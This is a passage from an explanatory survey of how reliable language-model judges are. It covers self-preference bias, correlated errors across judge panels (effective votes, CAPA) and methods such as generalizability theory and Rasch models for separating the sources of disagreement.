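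GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than their quality warranted, and the GPT and Claude judges did the same for answers from their own families. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. The inflation was small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most average scores lay between 0.9 and 1, so it could change which of two leading models ranked higher.

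The regression controls for quality only as well as the human scores measure it. Alpha between the annotators averaged 0.28, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. If their scores missed some of what made GPT-4o's answers better, the regression would count the higher scores GPT-4o gave for those qualities as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and repeated the analysis with scores from models outside the family in place of human scores. The results were similar, which makes missed quality a less likely explanation, but the human and outside-model scores could both have missed the same qualities.

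### Tests that found no family effect

Mukherjee and colleagues found no family preference when models judged answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They measured how much each judge favored one of three answers, then subtracted how much people and judges from other families favored it. The three remaining differences were at most 0.035 standard deviations in either direction, and none was statistically significant. In Ansari and colleagues' simulated consultations, self-preference on standardized scores was 0.25 to 0.30.

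The choice of judges may partly explain the contrast. Several judges related to Sarvam-M, one of the models that wrote the answers, were versions that Mukherjee and colleagues had trained on human labels, which could have weakened any preference for its answers. The judges also agreed little with one another on these questions, with an average correlation of only 0.18 between their scores. A family's style may also be less recognizable in Kannada than in English.

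In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) tested what models know about English and Kiswahili for teaching children to read. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash marked short answers, such as the Kiswahili term for the negated form of a verb. The researchers checked whether a judge was more likely to accept an answer that the other two rejected when the answer came from its own company's models. They found no meaningful self-preference in either language.

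Two of these judges, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, had favored their own medical answers by 2.22 and 0.65 places, so the task probably matters more than the model. The language benchmark's judges had little room for preference because they had a list of accepted answers and could overlook only differences in capital letters, hyphens and spacing. All three agreed on 92.1% of the English answers and 97.0% of the Kiswahili ones, so no judge could have been the only lenient one on more than 7.9% of the English answers or 3.0% of the Kiswahili ones.

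The medical judges, by contrast, had to rank long answers without ties, and five of the eight models had average places between 3.4 and 4.6. When answers are close in quality, a slight preference can move an answer several places. GPT-5.6 Sol raised its own answers by nearly three places, but by only 0.32 points on a 0-to-5 scale.

Yes/no criteria do not reliably prevent self-preference, however. Pombal, Rei and Martins found it under such criteria in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which used medical conversations, programming tasks and instructions with checkable requirements. In the medical and programming tasks, self-preference was stronger for longer outputs, which fits the contrast between long medical answers and short language answers. Ansari and colleagues found less self-preference on medical answers that were longer than usual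 for a model, but more on longer consultations. Giving the same judges long and short answers to the same questions would help to separate the effect of length from that of the task.

### Agreement also depends on the quality of the work

Judges may disagree more about one author's work than another's without favoring anyone. In *Autorubric*, a Claude model and a Gemini model judged reports from three AI research systems and agreed least on those from Google's Gemini system, which could be mistaken for family preference.

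| Research system | Raw agreement | Kappa | Gemini judge's average score minus Claude judge's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 82.9% | 0.65 | +0.04 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 77.2% | 0.50 | +0.15 |
| Gemini DeepResearch | 75.4% | 0.40 | +0.12 |

The last column, on a scale from 0 to 1, suggests that the Gemini judge did not strongly favor its own family. It was more lenient than the other judge on all three systems, but the gap was largest for OpenAI's reports, which came from neither judge's family. If the Gemini judge strongly favored its own family, the gap should have been largest for Gemini's reports.

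Report quality is a more likely explanation than family preference. Both judges rated Grok3's reports lowest and Gemini's highest, and it is easier to agree that a topic is missing than to agree whether a brief mention is enough. Differences in how many criteria each system met explain only part of the gap in kappa, since Grok3's reports would still have had a kappa of about 0.58 with the same chance agreement as Gemini's. Before attributing disagreement about a model's work to family preference, researchers should check whether the judges disagree as much about work of similar quality from an unrelated model.

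### Who wrote the questions

A model can also gain an advantage by writing the test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had models write texts for translation and score the translations. Models did better on texts they had written, and also when they were the judge. Added together, the two advantages were large enough for each model to rank itself first, against the consensus of the others. More varied source texts reduced the bias but did not remove it.

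*Silencer* (2025) found a similar bias in mathematics and language questions when a model wrote both the questions and the reference answers. However, some models did worse on tests written by models. Wrong reference answers could contribute to this bias, because a model that repeats its own mistake is marked correct.

An older experiment suggests that checking the reference answers may help. Roemmele and Gordon (2024), in *From Test-Taking to Test-Making*, had eleven models write commonsense questions, each with a more plausible and a less plausible answer. Depending on the model, people confirmed the intended answer for 10% to 46% of the questions. All eleven models then answered the confirmed questions. On average, the models scored 81% on their own questions and 80% on the others', so writing the questions gave almost no advantage. The models were much weaker than current ones, and some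 of the sets had only about 30 questions.

These three studies measured how well models scored, not how much judges agreed, so they don't show whether a question's author affects agreement between judges. The same gap exists for rubrics, since Han and Kim used only one editor. A direct test would have one model from each family write a rubric for the same task, then have judges from every family score the same answers with each rubric. If judges from the same family agreed unusually well only when a model from that family had written the rubric, the rubric's authorship would be the likely cause.

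## Nine judges with shared errors

A panel of judges from several companies doesn't depend on one model family, but the judges can still make the same mistakes. If the shop asked nine judges about a vague reply and all nine misread it, the panel would be unanimous and wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often this happens, using questions that 100 people had already answered.

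### How nine votes become two

Each question gives the judge two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first says that a man is playing guitar on a stage, "a man is performing" follows from it, "the stage is empty" contradicts it, and "the man is famous" does neither. Kohli drew 1,000 of these questions from MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, with equal numbers on which people had disagreed a little, moderately and a lot. The answer that most of the 100 annotators had chosen counted as correct.

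Two of the nine judges came from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. They included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Their error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every item the judge got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right, then correlated the two lists for each of the 36 pairs of judges. The correlation is 0 if two judges err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. Across the pairs, it averaged 0.391 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

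The effective number of votes translates this average into a number of independent judges. If k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For this panel, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18.

The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it for samples of people who resemble one another. The share of judges that err varies from item to item. If the judges are independent, the variance of this share is inversely proportional to the number of judges, because individual errors cancel out. Correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (k − 1)r, so the share varies as much with these nine judges as it would with about two independent ones.

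Each added judge helps less than the one before. Five judges with the same average correlation would have 1.95 effective votes, and an unlimited number would have 1/0.391, or 2.56. Kohli found similar effective vote counts on two related datasets (2.35 and 2.48) and on RewardBench (1.99).

The panel's majority vote was correct on 72.0% of the MNLI items, while its best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was correct on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached 94%. On the other three datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But a team needs known correct answers to identify the best judge, and without them it may still prefer a panel to the risk of picking a poor judge.

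### Unanimous and wrong

If the nine judges' errors had been independent, the share of items all nine got right would have equaled the product of their accuracies, and the share all nine got wrong would have equaled the product of their error rates.

| | Observed | With independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| All nine right | 290 items | about 29 items |
| All nine wrong | 51 items | about 0.04 items |

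Kohli's statement that independence predicts fewer than one such item therefore applies only to the 51 items. Both outcomes were far more common than chance would produce, but independent judges would still occasionally have all been right on the same item.

Judges that are all wrong don't always agree, because each item has two wrong answers. The nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right on 290 and wrong on 29. The panel was therefore wrong 9.1% of the time when it was unanimous, compared with 36.9% when at least one judge dissented. A unanimous answer was more likely to be right, but unanimity was much weaker evidence than it would have been from nine independent judges.

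Some of these shared errors are debatable. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's supposedly wrong answer. But ambiguity only partly explains the shared errors, because the panel had just 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

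Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels from the 100 annotations for each item, and these panels had 5.79 effective votes. The simulation probably overstates how independent people are, because it drew each label separately and so couldn't reproduce habits that particular annotators share across items.

### What the effective number of votes leaves out

The formula uses only the average correlation between pairs of judges, but two panels with the same average can perform very differently. Suppose two panels, each with judges A, B and C, score the same four replies.

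| Reply | Judges in error, panel 1 | Judges in error, panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A and B |
| 2 | B | A and C |
| 3 | C | B and C |
| 4 | A, B and C | none |

In both panels, every judge is wrong on half the replies, and any two judges' errors are uncorrelated. The formula gives each panel three effective votes. But the majority is wrong on one reply in panel 1 and three in panel 2, and all the judges are wrong on the same reply only in panel 1.

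*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often every model in a group fails at once. Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The count is small, but it suggests that all the models fail on some problems for a common reason that pairwise correlations don't capture.

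The effective number of votes is also an average over all items, but a new vote matters most on close decisions. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven judges of code with a separate verification signal. Changing one vote can reverse the majority only if the panel is split 4–3. On those items, the signal raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points. In a larger test with a less accurate signal, the panel's accuracy improved even though its effective number of votes did not detectably change.

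A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labeling for online shopping, used 21 judge configurations with an average error correlation of 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. The panel outperformed every individual judge in it.

### What makes errors coincide

Difficulty could explain the shared errors, since even judges with nothing else in common will err more often on hard items. To test this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. This kept the effect of human disagreement but removed any other link between the judges, and the average correlation between their errors fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

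Human disagreement therefore explains little of the correlation. Other kinds of difficulty could explain more, because an item can be easy for people and hard for models. On 26 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, the panel reported a contradiction where most people saw none. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

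In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for causes in the models themselves. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other by Stanford's HELM project. They also had models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For the leaderboards, they measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

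| Dataset | Models | Items | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% | 34% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% | 61% |
| Résumés | 20 | 1,800 | not applicable | not applicable | 42% |

The last column shows how much of the variation between pairs of models could be explained by the models' characteristics in Kim and colleagues' analysis. For the résumés, where ratings have no single wrong answer, they analyzed the correlation between the models' deviations from human ratings.

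Models agreed more on wrong answers if they shared a developer or an architecture, were similar in size, or were more accurate. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to agreement and a shared architecture added 7.6. Two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed 5 points more than two average ones. On HELM, the same difference in accuracy added 13.5 points, while a shared developer added only 2.2. Data on architecture and size were available only for Hugging Face.

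A panel of the best model from each company may therefore share more errors than a more mixed one. Consistent with this, Kohli found that a panel of the most accurate judge from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, compared with an average of 2.09 for all panels of seven. Judges from the same company had an average error correlation of 0.436, only slightly above the 0.389 for judges from different companies. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the most similar of all was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

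Strong models may share errors for reasons other than their higher accuracy. The questions that two strong models both miss are harder, and more of them may have one especially tempting wrong answer. If the answer key contains mistakes, strong models will also seem to share errors on questions they both answered correctly.

Shared errors can distort scores even if a judge has no preference for any author. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker model answers 60 of those 80 correctly but none of the other 20. If both give the same wrong answer on 12 of those 20, the judge gives the weaker model 72% instead of 60%. A perfect model would get only 80%, because the judge would mark it wrong on the 20 questions the judge got wrong. In the leaderboard data, judges overrated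 models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

### Correcting similarity for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement says little about whether they make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA that corrects for this. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

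CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For each question, CAPA calculates the chance that the two models would pick the same answer option if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. Observed agreement is the average of this chance over all questions.

The correction for accuracy lies in how CAPA defines chance agreement. Kappa calculates it from how often each model uses each label, and CAPA from how often each model is right:

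chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)m

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct answer, which roughly equal their accuracies. The term m is the chance that two random wrong answers match, which is 1/3 when every question has four options.

Suppose two models are each 90% accurate, two others are each 50% accurate, and each pair agrees on 85% of four-option questions. If all four models choose options A to D equally often, kappa is 0.80 for both pairs. Chance agreement under CAPA is 0.81 for the accurate pair and 0.33 for the other, giving CAPA scores of 0.20 and 0.78. The accurate models agree mostly because both are usually right, while the weaker models must be choosing many of the same wrong answers.

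CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, while the correlation Kohli used treats them as the same error. On 22 items, for example, all nine judges were wrong but did not all give the same answer.

Goel and colleagues gave nine judges 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions and had them decide, without an answer key, which were correct. Judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Models more similar to the judge also tended to be more accurate, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

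A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own ability to answer the question, so it will accept a wrong answer that it would also have given. This may partly explain the family preference described in the previous section. Goel and colleagues point out that their correlations don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. To show causation, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

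In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models were more similar to one another, even across developers. CAPA corrects for accuracy, so the models weren't agreeing more just because they were right more often.

### Why mixing families helps only a little

If judges from different families have less similar errors, a mixed panel should agree on fewer wrong verdicts. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models from five families. The models decided whether claims were true, and the researchers counted how often two models accepted the same false claim, which they call false agreement. It depends on how many false claims each model accepts (p₁ and p₂) and on the correlation r between their errors:

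false agreement = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. For the shop, p₁ and p₂ would be the shares of bad replies that the first and second judges wrongly pass.

| Bad replies each judge passes | Correlation of errors | Bad replies both judges pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
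| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 helps less than replacing both judges with slightly more accurate ones. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in their data. The average correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but the rates of false agreement were close, at 8.9% and 9.8%. With a second method of reading the models' verdicts, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

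Both methods used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a verdict from a model's internal activity, so the results may not carry over exactly to written verdicts. Chen's data on written answers suggest that they carry over roughly. Among 15 recent models, the average error correlation on a mixture of benchmarks was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On a harder one, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

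Gorbett and colleagues also tested the models' own yes/no answers. On three datasets of harder claims, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. On simple factual statements, the figure was below 3%. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so judges that reason before answering might do better.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest that family probably matters so little because some claims, such as popular misconceptions, mislead every model. However, Goel and colleagues found that models' errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Both can be true if a question's difficulty matters less than whether it has one particularly tempting wrong answer.

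### High agreement, poor predictions

Judges can agree closely on a task that none of them does well. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) had judges predict the winners of real A/B tests from screenshots. In an A/B test, a website randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page and counts which version leads to more sales or sign-ups. Each judge voted 16 times per test, and its majority vote counted as its prediction.

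| Judges compared | Tests | Kappa between judges | Each judge's kappa with the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 159 | 0.74 | 0.21, 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with two different prompts | 158 | 0.88 | 0.21, 0.18 |

The two models' judgments agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as with the real outcomes, and judgments from the two prompts agreed with each other four to five times as strongly as with the outcomes. On the 34 tests where both models were unanimous across their 16 votes, they always chose the same page.

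Both models come from Google, so a panel from several companies might agree less. Dooskin also works for a company that sells such predictions, although these results don't make the product look good. Some of the recorded outcomes are also unreliable, because 148 of the 336 winners came from tests without a statistically significant result. That doesn't explain the low kappas, since Gemini 3 Flash did no better on the significant results alone (0.11, with an interval that includes zero).

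The main problem may be that a screenshot doesn't show what visitors will do. Fifteen people who had run A/B tests judged 50 pairs of pages, and their average kappa was 0.53 with one another but −0.03 with the outcomes. Like the models, they seem to have shared ideas about what makes a good page, but those ideas did not predict which page won.

Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar gap in the comparison with human raters described earlier, which used 1,182 answers, five judges and three raters per answer. The table gives average correlations between individual scorers.

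| Criterion | Between judges | Between people | Judges with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality, which has a checkable answer | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, the judges apparently agreed on something other than what people valued. The gap between their agreement with one another and their agreement with people was wider when they chose the better of two answers to health questions. There, kappa was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people.

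Averaging several judges reduced the gap but did not close it. To compare judges and people fairly, Mukherjee and colleagues set aside one human rater, then correlated that rater's scores and the judges' scores with the average of the other two raters. On linguistic acceptability, the correlation was about 0.25 for a single judge, 0.38 for the average of all five, and 0.43 for the rater set aside. They estimate that even an unlimited number of such judges would reach only about 0.40. On hallucinations, the estimated limit was 0.43, close to the rater's 0.44. On task quality, the average of just two judges did better than the rater.

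### Shared competence or shared error

Judges can also agree because they all get the answer right, as the task quality results suggest. Kohli's panel was right far more often when it was unanimous. But accuracy can vary widely at the same level of agreement. In the shop's second week, its two judges agreed on 90 of 100 replies, with a kappa of 0.80. The table shows two ways that could happen, assuming each judge is right on half of the replies they disagree on.

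| | Mostly shared competence | Many shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90 | 65 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 25 |
| One right, one wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Kappa between the judges | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy of each judge | 95% | 70% |

The shop cannot distinguish these cases using only the verdicts. Making the judges agree more, for example by rewriting the rubric, wouldn't help, and neither would a shared reading of an unclear rule, like the one most judges adopted in the Thai bar exam. The shop needs correct answers or independent human labels.

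Running one judge repeatedly is no substitute for using independent judges. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) had older GPT-4.1 models answer difficult science and mathematics questions 50 times each. Answers that a model repeated more often were more likely to be correct, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. When the largest model gave the same answer to a science question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases.

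The shop can detect some of its judges' shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The shop could ask its judges separately whether a reply breaks its terms and whether it complies with them. This gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors, because it can't distinguish judges that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one from judges that are right.

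To estimate how many errors the judges share, the manager should label a random sample of the replies on which they agree. Labeling only the replies on which they disagree would miss every shared error. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if the manager finds no mistakes in 30 agreed verdicts, up to about 10% of the rest could still be wrong. The manager should also label the replies without seeing the judges' verdicts, since labels influenced by those verdicts would hide shared errors. Labels from another language model have a similar weakness.

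Where the right verdict is a matter of opinion, one person's labels aren't enough. The shop could have three employees label the same replies, then set aside each employee's labels in turn, as Mukherjee and colleagues did. If the judges match the other two employees about as well as the third does, the judges' agreement with one another probably reflects what the employees value. If the judges match much less well, they are probably agreeing on something else.

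## Separating the causes with crossed ratings

Most of the experiments so far changed only one thing, such as a clause of the rubric or the author's name. But the shop may not know what to change. Its rubric may be vague, one judge may be stricter than the other, and both may vary from run to run. If every judge scores every reply under every version of the instructions, a statistical model can estimate how much each of these contributes to the disagreement.

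Two methods from educational testing can separate the causes of disagreement in crossed ratings. Generalizability theory estimates how much each source contributes to the disagreement. The Rasch model estimates how severe each judge is and shows where a judge is harsher or more lenient than usual.

### Dividing the variance

Suppose several models score the shop's 100 replies from 1 to 10, using several prompts that word the same rubric differently. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, treats each score as a sum of effects. Each effect has a variance component, which measures how much the scores vary because of it.

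| Component | What it measures | What it does to the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Item | differences between replies that hold across models and prompts | provides the signal |
| Model | differences in severity between models | shifts all replies equally |
| Prompt | differences in severity between wordings | shifts all replies equally |
| Model-by-prompt | a wording that makes some models more severe than others | shifts all replies equally |
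| Item-by-model | models that rank the replies differently | reorders replies |
| Item-by-prompt | wordings that rank the replies differently | reorders replies |
| Remainder | the three-way interaction and variation between runs | reorders replies |

If the shop only wants to find its worst replies, it can ignore the components that shift all replies equally. The reliability of the ranking, called the generalizability coefficient, is then

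reliability = item / (item + item-by-model/m + item-by-prompt/p + remainder/(m × p))

where m is the number of models and p the number of prompts that the shop averages over, with one run of each combination. If it sends back every reply that scores below 6, severity matters too. The denominator then also includes the model component divided by m, the prompt component divided by p, and the model-by-prompt component divided by m × p. The two versions differ in the same way as the ICC for consistency and the ICC for absolute agreement.

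Suppose the item variance is 0.50, item-by-model 0.20, item-by-prompt 0.05 and the remainder 0.15.

| Models | Prompts | Calculation | Reliability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15) | 0.56 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.20 + 0.0125 + 0.0375) | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.025 + 0.0375) | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.0375) | 0.78 |

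The last three designs all take four requests per reply, but using four models works best because the largest source of error is that models rank the replies differently. More prompts don't reduce that error, so a single model could reach only 0.50/0.70, or 0.71, even with unlimited prompts. Sending the same request to the same model four times would give at most 0.63.

The variance components also suggest what to fix. If the model component is large, the shop should adjust the severe judges' scores. If the item-by-prompt component is large, it should look more closely at the prompts' wording. If the item-by-model component is large, it should read the replies that the models rank differently.

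### A simulated study of politeness

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates the method on 120 requests in which learners of English ask a professor for more time. Three models rate how appropriate each request is from 0 to 5, using four wordings of the same rubric and five runs of each combination, for a total of 7,200 ratings. Kishore simulated all the data, so the numbers illustrate the method but are not evidence about real models.

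| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Models | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Prompts | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Model-by-prompt | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Request-by-model | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Request-by-prompt | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Three-way interaction | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Variation between runs | 0.108 | 6.7% |

Self-agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94 between runs of the same model and prompt, but repeated runs can reveal only the last row of the table. When differences between models and prompts also count as error, a single rating has a reliability of 0.74 for ranking the requests and 0.67 for their absolute scores.

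Running one model with one prompt five times raises the reliability of the ranking only from 0.74 to 0.78. Using two models with two prompts each raises it to 0.88 with four requests. By the same formula, four models with one prompt would reach 0.89, so adding models helps slightly more than adding prompts here too.

These figures treat the three models as a sample of all the models a researcher might have used. If the researcher cares only about the joint verdict of these three, the models' own preferences count as part of what the scores measure. The reliability of the full set of 12 combinations then rises from 0.93 to 0.98, but the researcher can no longer generalize from the scores to other models.

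### Twelve judges and 977 essays

The preregistered study *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) estimated the components from real scores. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each model scored every essay three times on five competencies, which together were worth up to 1,000 points. The main experiment used a single wording of the rubric, so it has no prompt component.

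| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essay topics | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essays on the same topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judges | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge-by-topic | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge-by-essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Variation between runs | 1,877 | 7.8% |

The formula above turns these components into reliabilities, counting differences between topics as part of the signal.

| Design | Ranking the essays | Absolute scores |
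|---|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| One judge, four runs | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Four judges, one run each | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Severity accounts for much of the difference between the two columns. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower, a gap of 219 points. Correlations with the human scores would not reveal this gap, because they fell between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve judges.

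Two trained people had scored each essay in a second English set, and their averages differed by about 1% of the scale. The eleven models' averages differed by 15–33% of the scale. Eleven judges would be expected to spread more widely than two, but the standard deviation of the models' severity was 8 to 15 times what the two people's scores imply.

Researchers can correct for a judge's severity with a few human scores. After Sunkavalli used 100 scored essays to remove each judge's average offset, the typical error on other essays fell from 191 to 160 points. The remaining error comes from judges' disagreements with people about particular essays and from errors in the human scores.

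The study also shows why an experiment has to keep the judge's version fixed. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, and replacing Amazon's Nova Lite with Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. If the shop rewrote its rubric in the same week as such an update, it could easily attribute the change in scores to the new wording. Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have detected four of the five version changes Sunkavalli tested.

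Two of the preregistered predictions failed. Sunkavalli expected that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people, but no reversal was larger than chance could produce. Sunkavalli also expected updates to change severity without changing agreement with people, but agreement changed too in four of the five updates.

### The Rasch model

Variance components show how much judges differ in severity, but not which judges are severe or on which questions. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used a statistical model called a Rasch model to identify both. Nine language models answered ten survey questions about social media comments. The questions range from whether a comment is negative to whether it calls for killing a large group of people, and most have five possible answers.

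The model predicts how likely a judge is to choose one answer, such as "strongly agree", over the one just below it, such as "agree":

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − judge's severity − threshold for answer k

P(k) is the probability of answer k. A question is difficult if only very hateful comments get a high answer on it. A severe judge is less likely than other judges to call a given comment hateful.

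For example, take a comment with a hatefulness of 1.5, a question with a difficulty of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5. For a judge with a severity of 0, the right-hand side is 0.5, so the judge is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely to choose the higher answer as the lower one. For a judge with a severity of 1, the right-hand side is −0.5, so the judge is only 0.61 times as likely. These odds of choosing the higher answer over the lower one vary with the comment and question, but the first judge's are always e ≈ 2.7 times the second's.

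The model can separate the three influences because this ratio is constant. Judges that answer the same questions about the same comments differ only in severity, and comments that the same judges rate on the same questions differ only in hatefulness. If the ratio between two judges changes from one question to another, the simple equation doesn't fit, and the misfit shows which judges and questions to examine.

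### How nine models rated hateful comments

Sachdeva and Boudol took the comments from a collection that 11,143 people had annotated. They used the human answers to set fixed values for each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty, then estimated the models' severity from 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings.

All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. Severity ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, so at each step up the scale, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful answer were about three times GPT-5.4's. When Sachdeva and Boudol tested 33 models on the same 70 comments, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to be more severe (r = 0.52). Models from the same company could differ widely.

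A judge's severity also depended on the question. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of the nine judges and ten questions, and 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant, far more than chance would produce. All nine judges were less severe than usual when asked whether a comment was hate speech, and they were generally more severe than usual on dehumanization, violence and genocide.

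One comment, for instance, swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. Sixty-five percent of the human raters called it dehumanizing, but only two of the nine models did. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the questions about extreme content more literally than people do, but apply the label "hate speech" to almost any negative language near a group's name.

Because all nine models apply the hate speech label so broadly, the habit separates them from people but not from one another.

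| Question | Alpha between models | Alpha between people | Average kappa, models with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it hate speech? | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Does it call for mass killing? | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

Of the ten questions, the one about hate speech had the lowest agreement between models and people, although the models agreed with one another on it more than people did. The question about mass killing had the lowest agreement between models, but the models matched people better on it than on the hate speech question. The exact values are hard to compare because the questions have different numbers of answers, which affects both coefficients.

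Judges can also agree closely when the rating scale doesn't work. On violence, alpha between the models was 0.76, but their thresholds were out of order, so moving up to a more extreme answer could require less hatefulness than the previous step. This typically happens when judges skip the middle answers, and merging those answers could help.

### Testing a cause through its interaction with the judge

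To test whether wording, information or an author label causes disagreement, the shop can add it to the crossed design as a condition and measure the interaction between the condition and the judge. For example, if two judges score the same replies with and without the shop's terms, the interaction is the difference between the two judges' average changes in score.

| | Judge 1's average | Judge 2's average | Gap |
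|---|---|---|---|
| Without the terms | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| With the terms, if both judges react alike | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| With the terms, if they react differently | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 |

In the second row, the terms lower both averages by a point and leave the gap between them unchanged. Only the third row contains an interaction, and it shows that missing information caused most of the difference in severity. Another interaction could widen the gap, as in Popov's tests, where the names of rival models raised Claude's scores and lowered Gemini's. Family preference is an interaction between the judge and the author's family, so a regression can estimate it.

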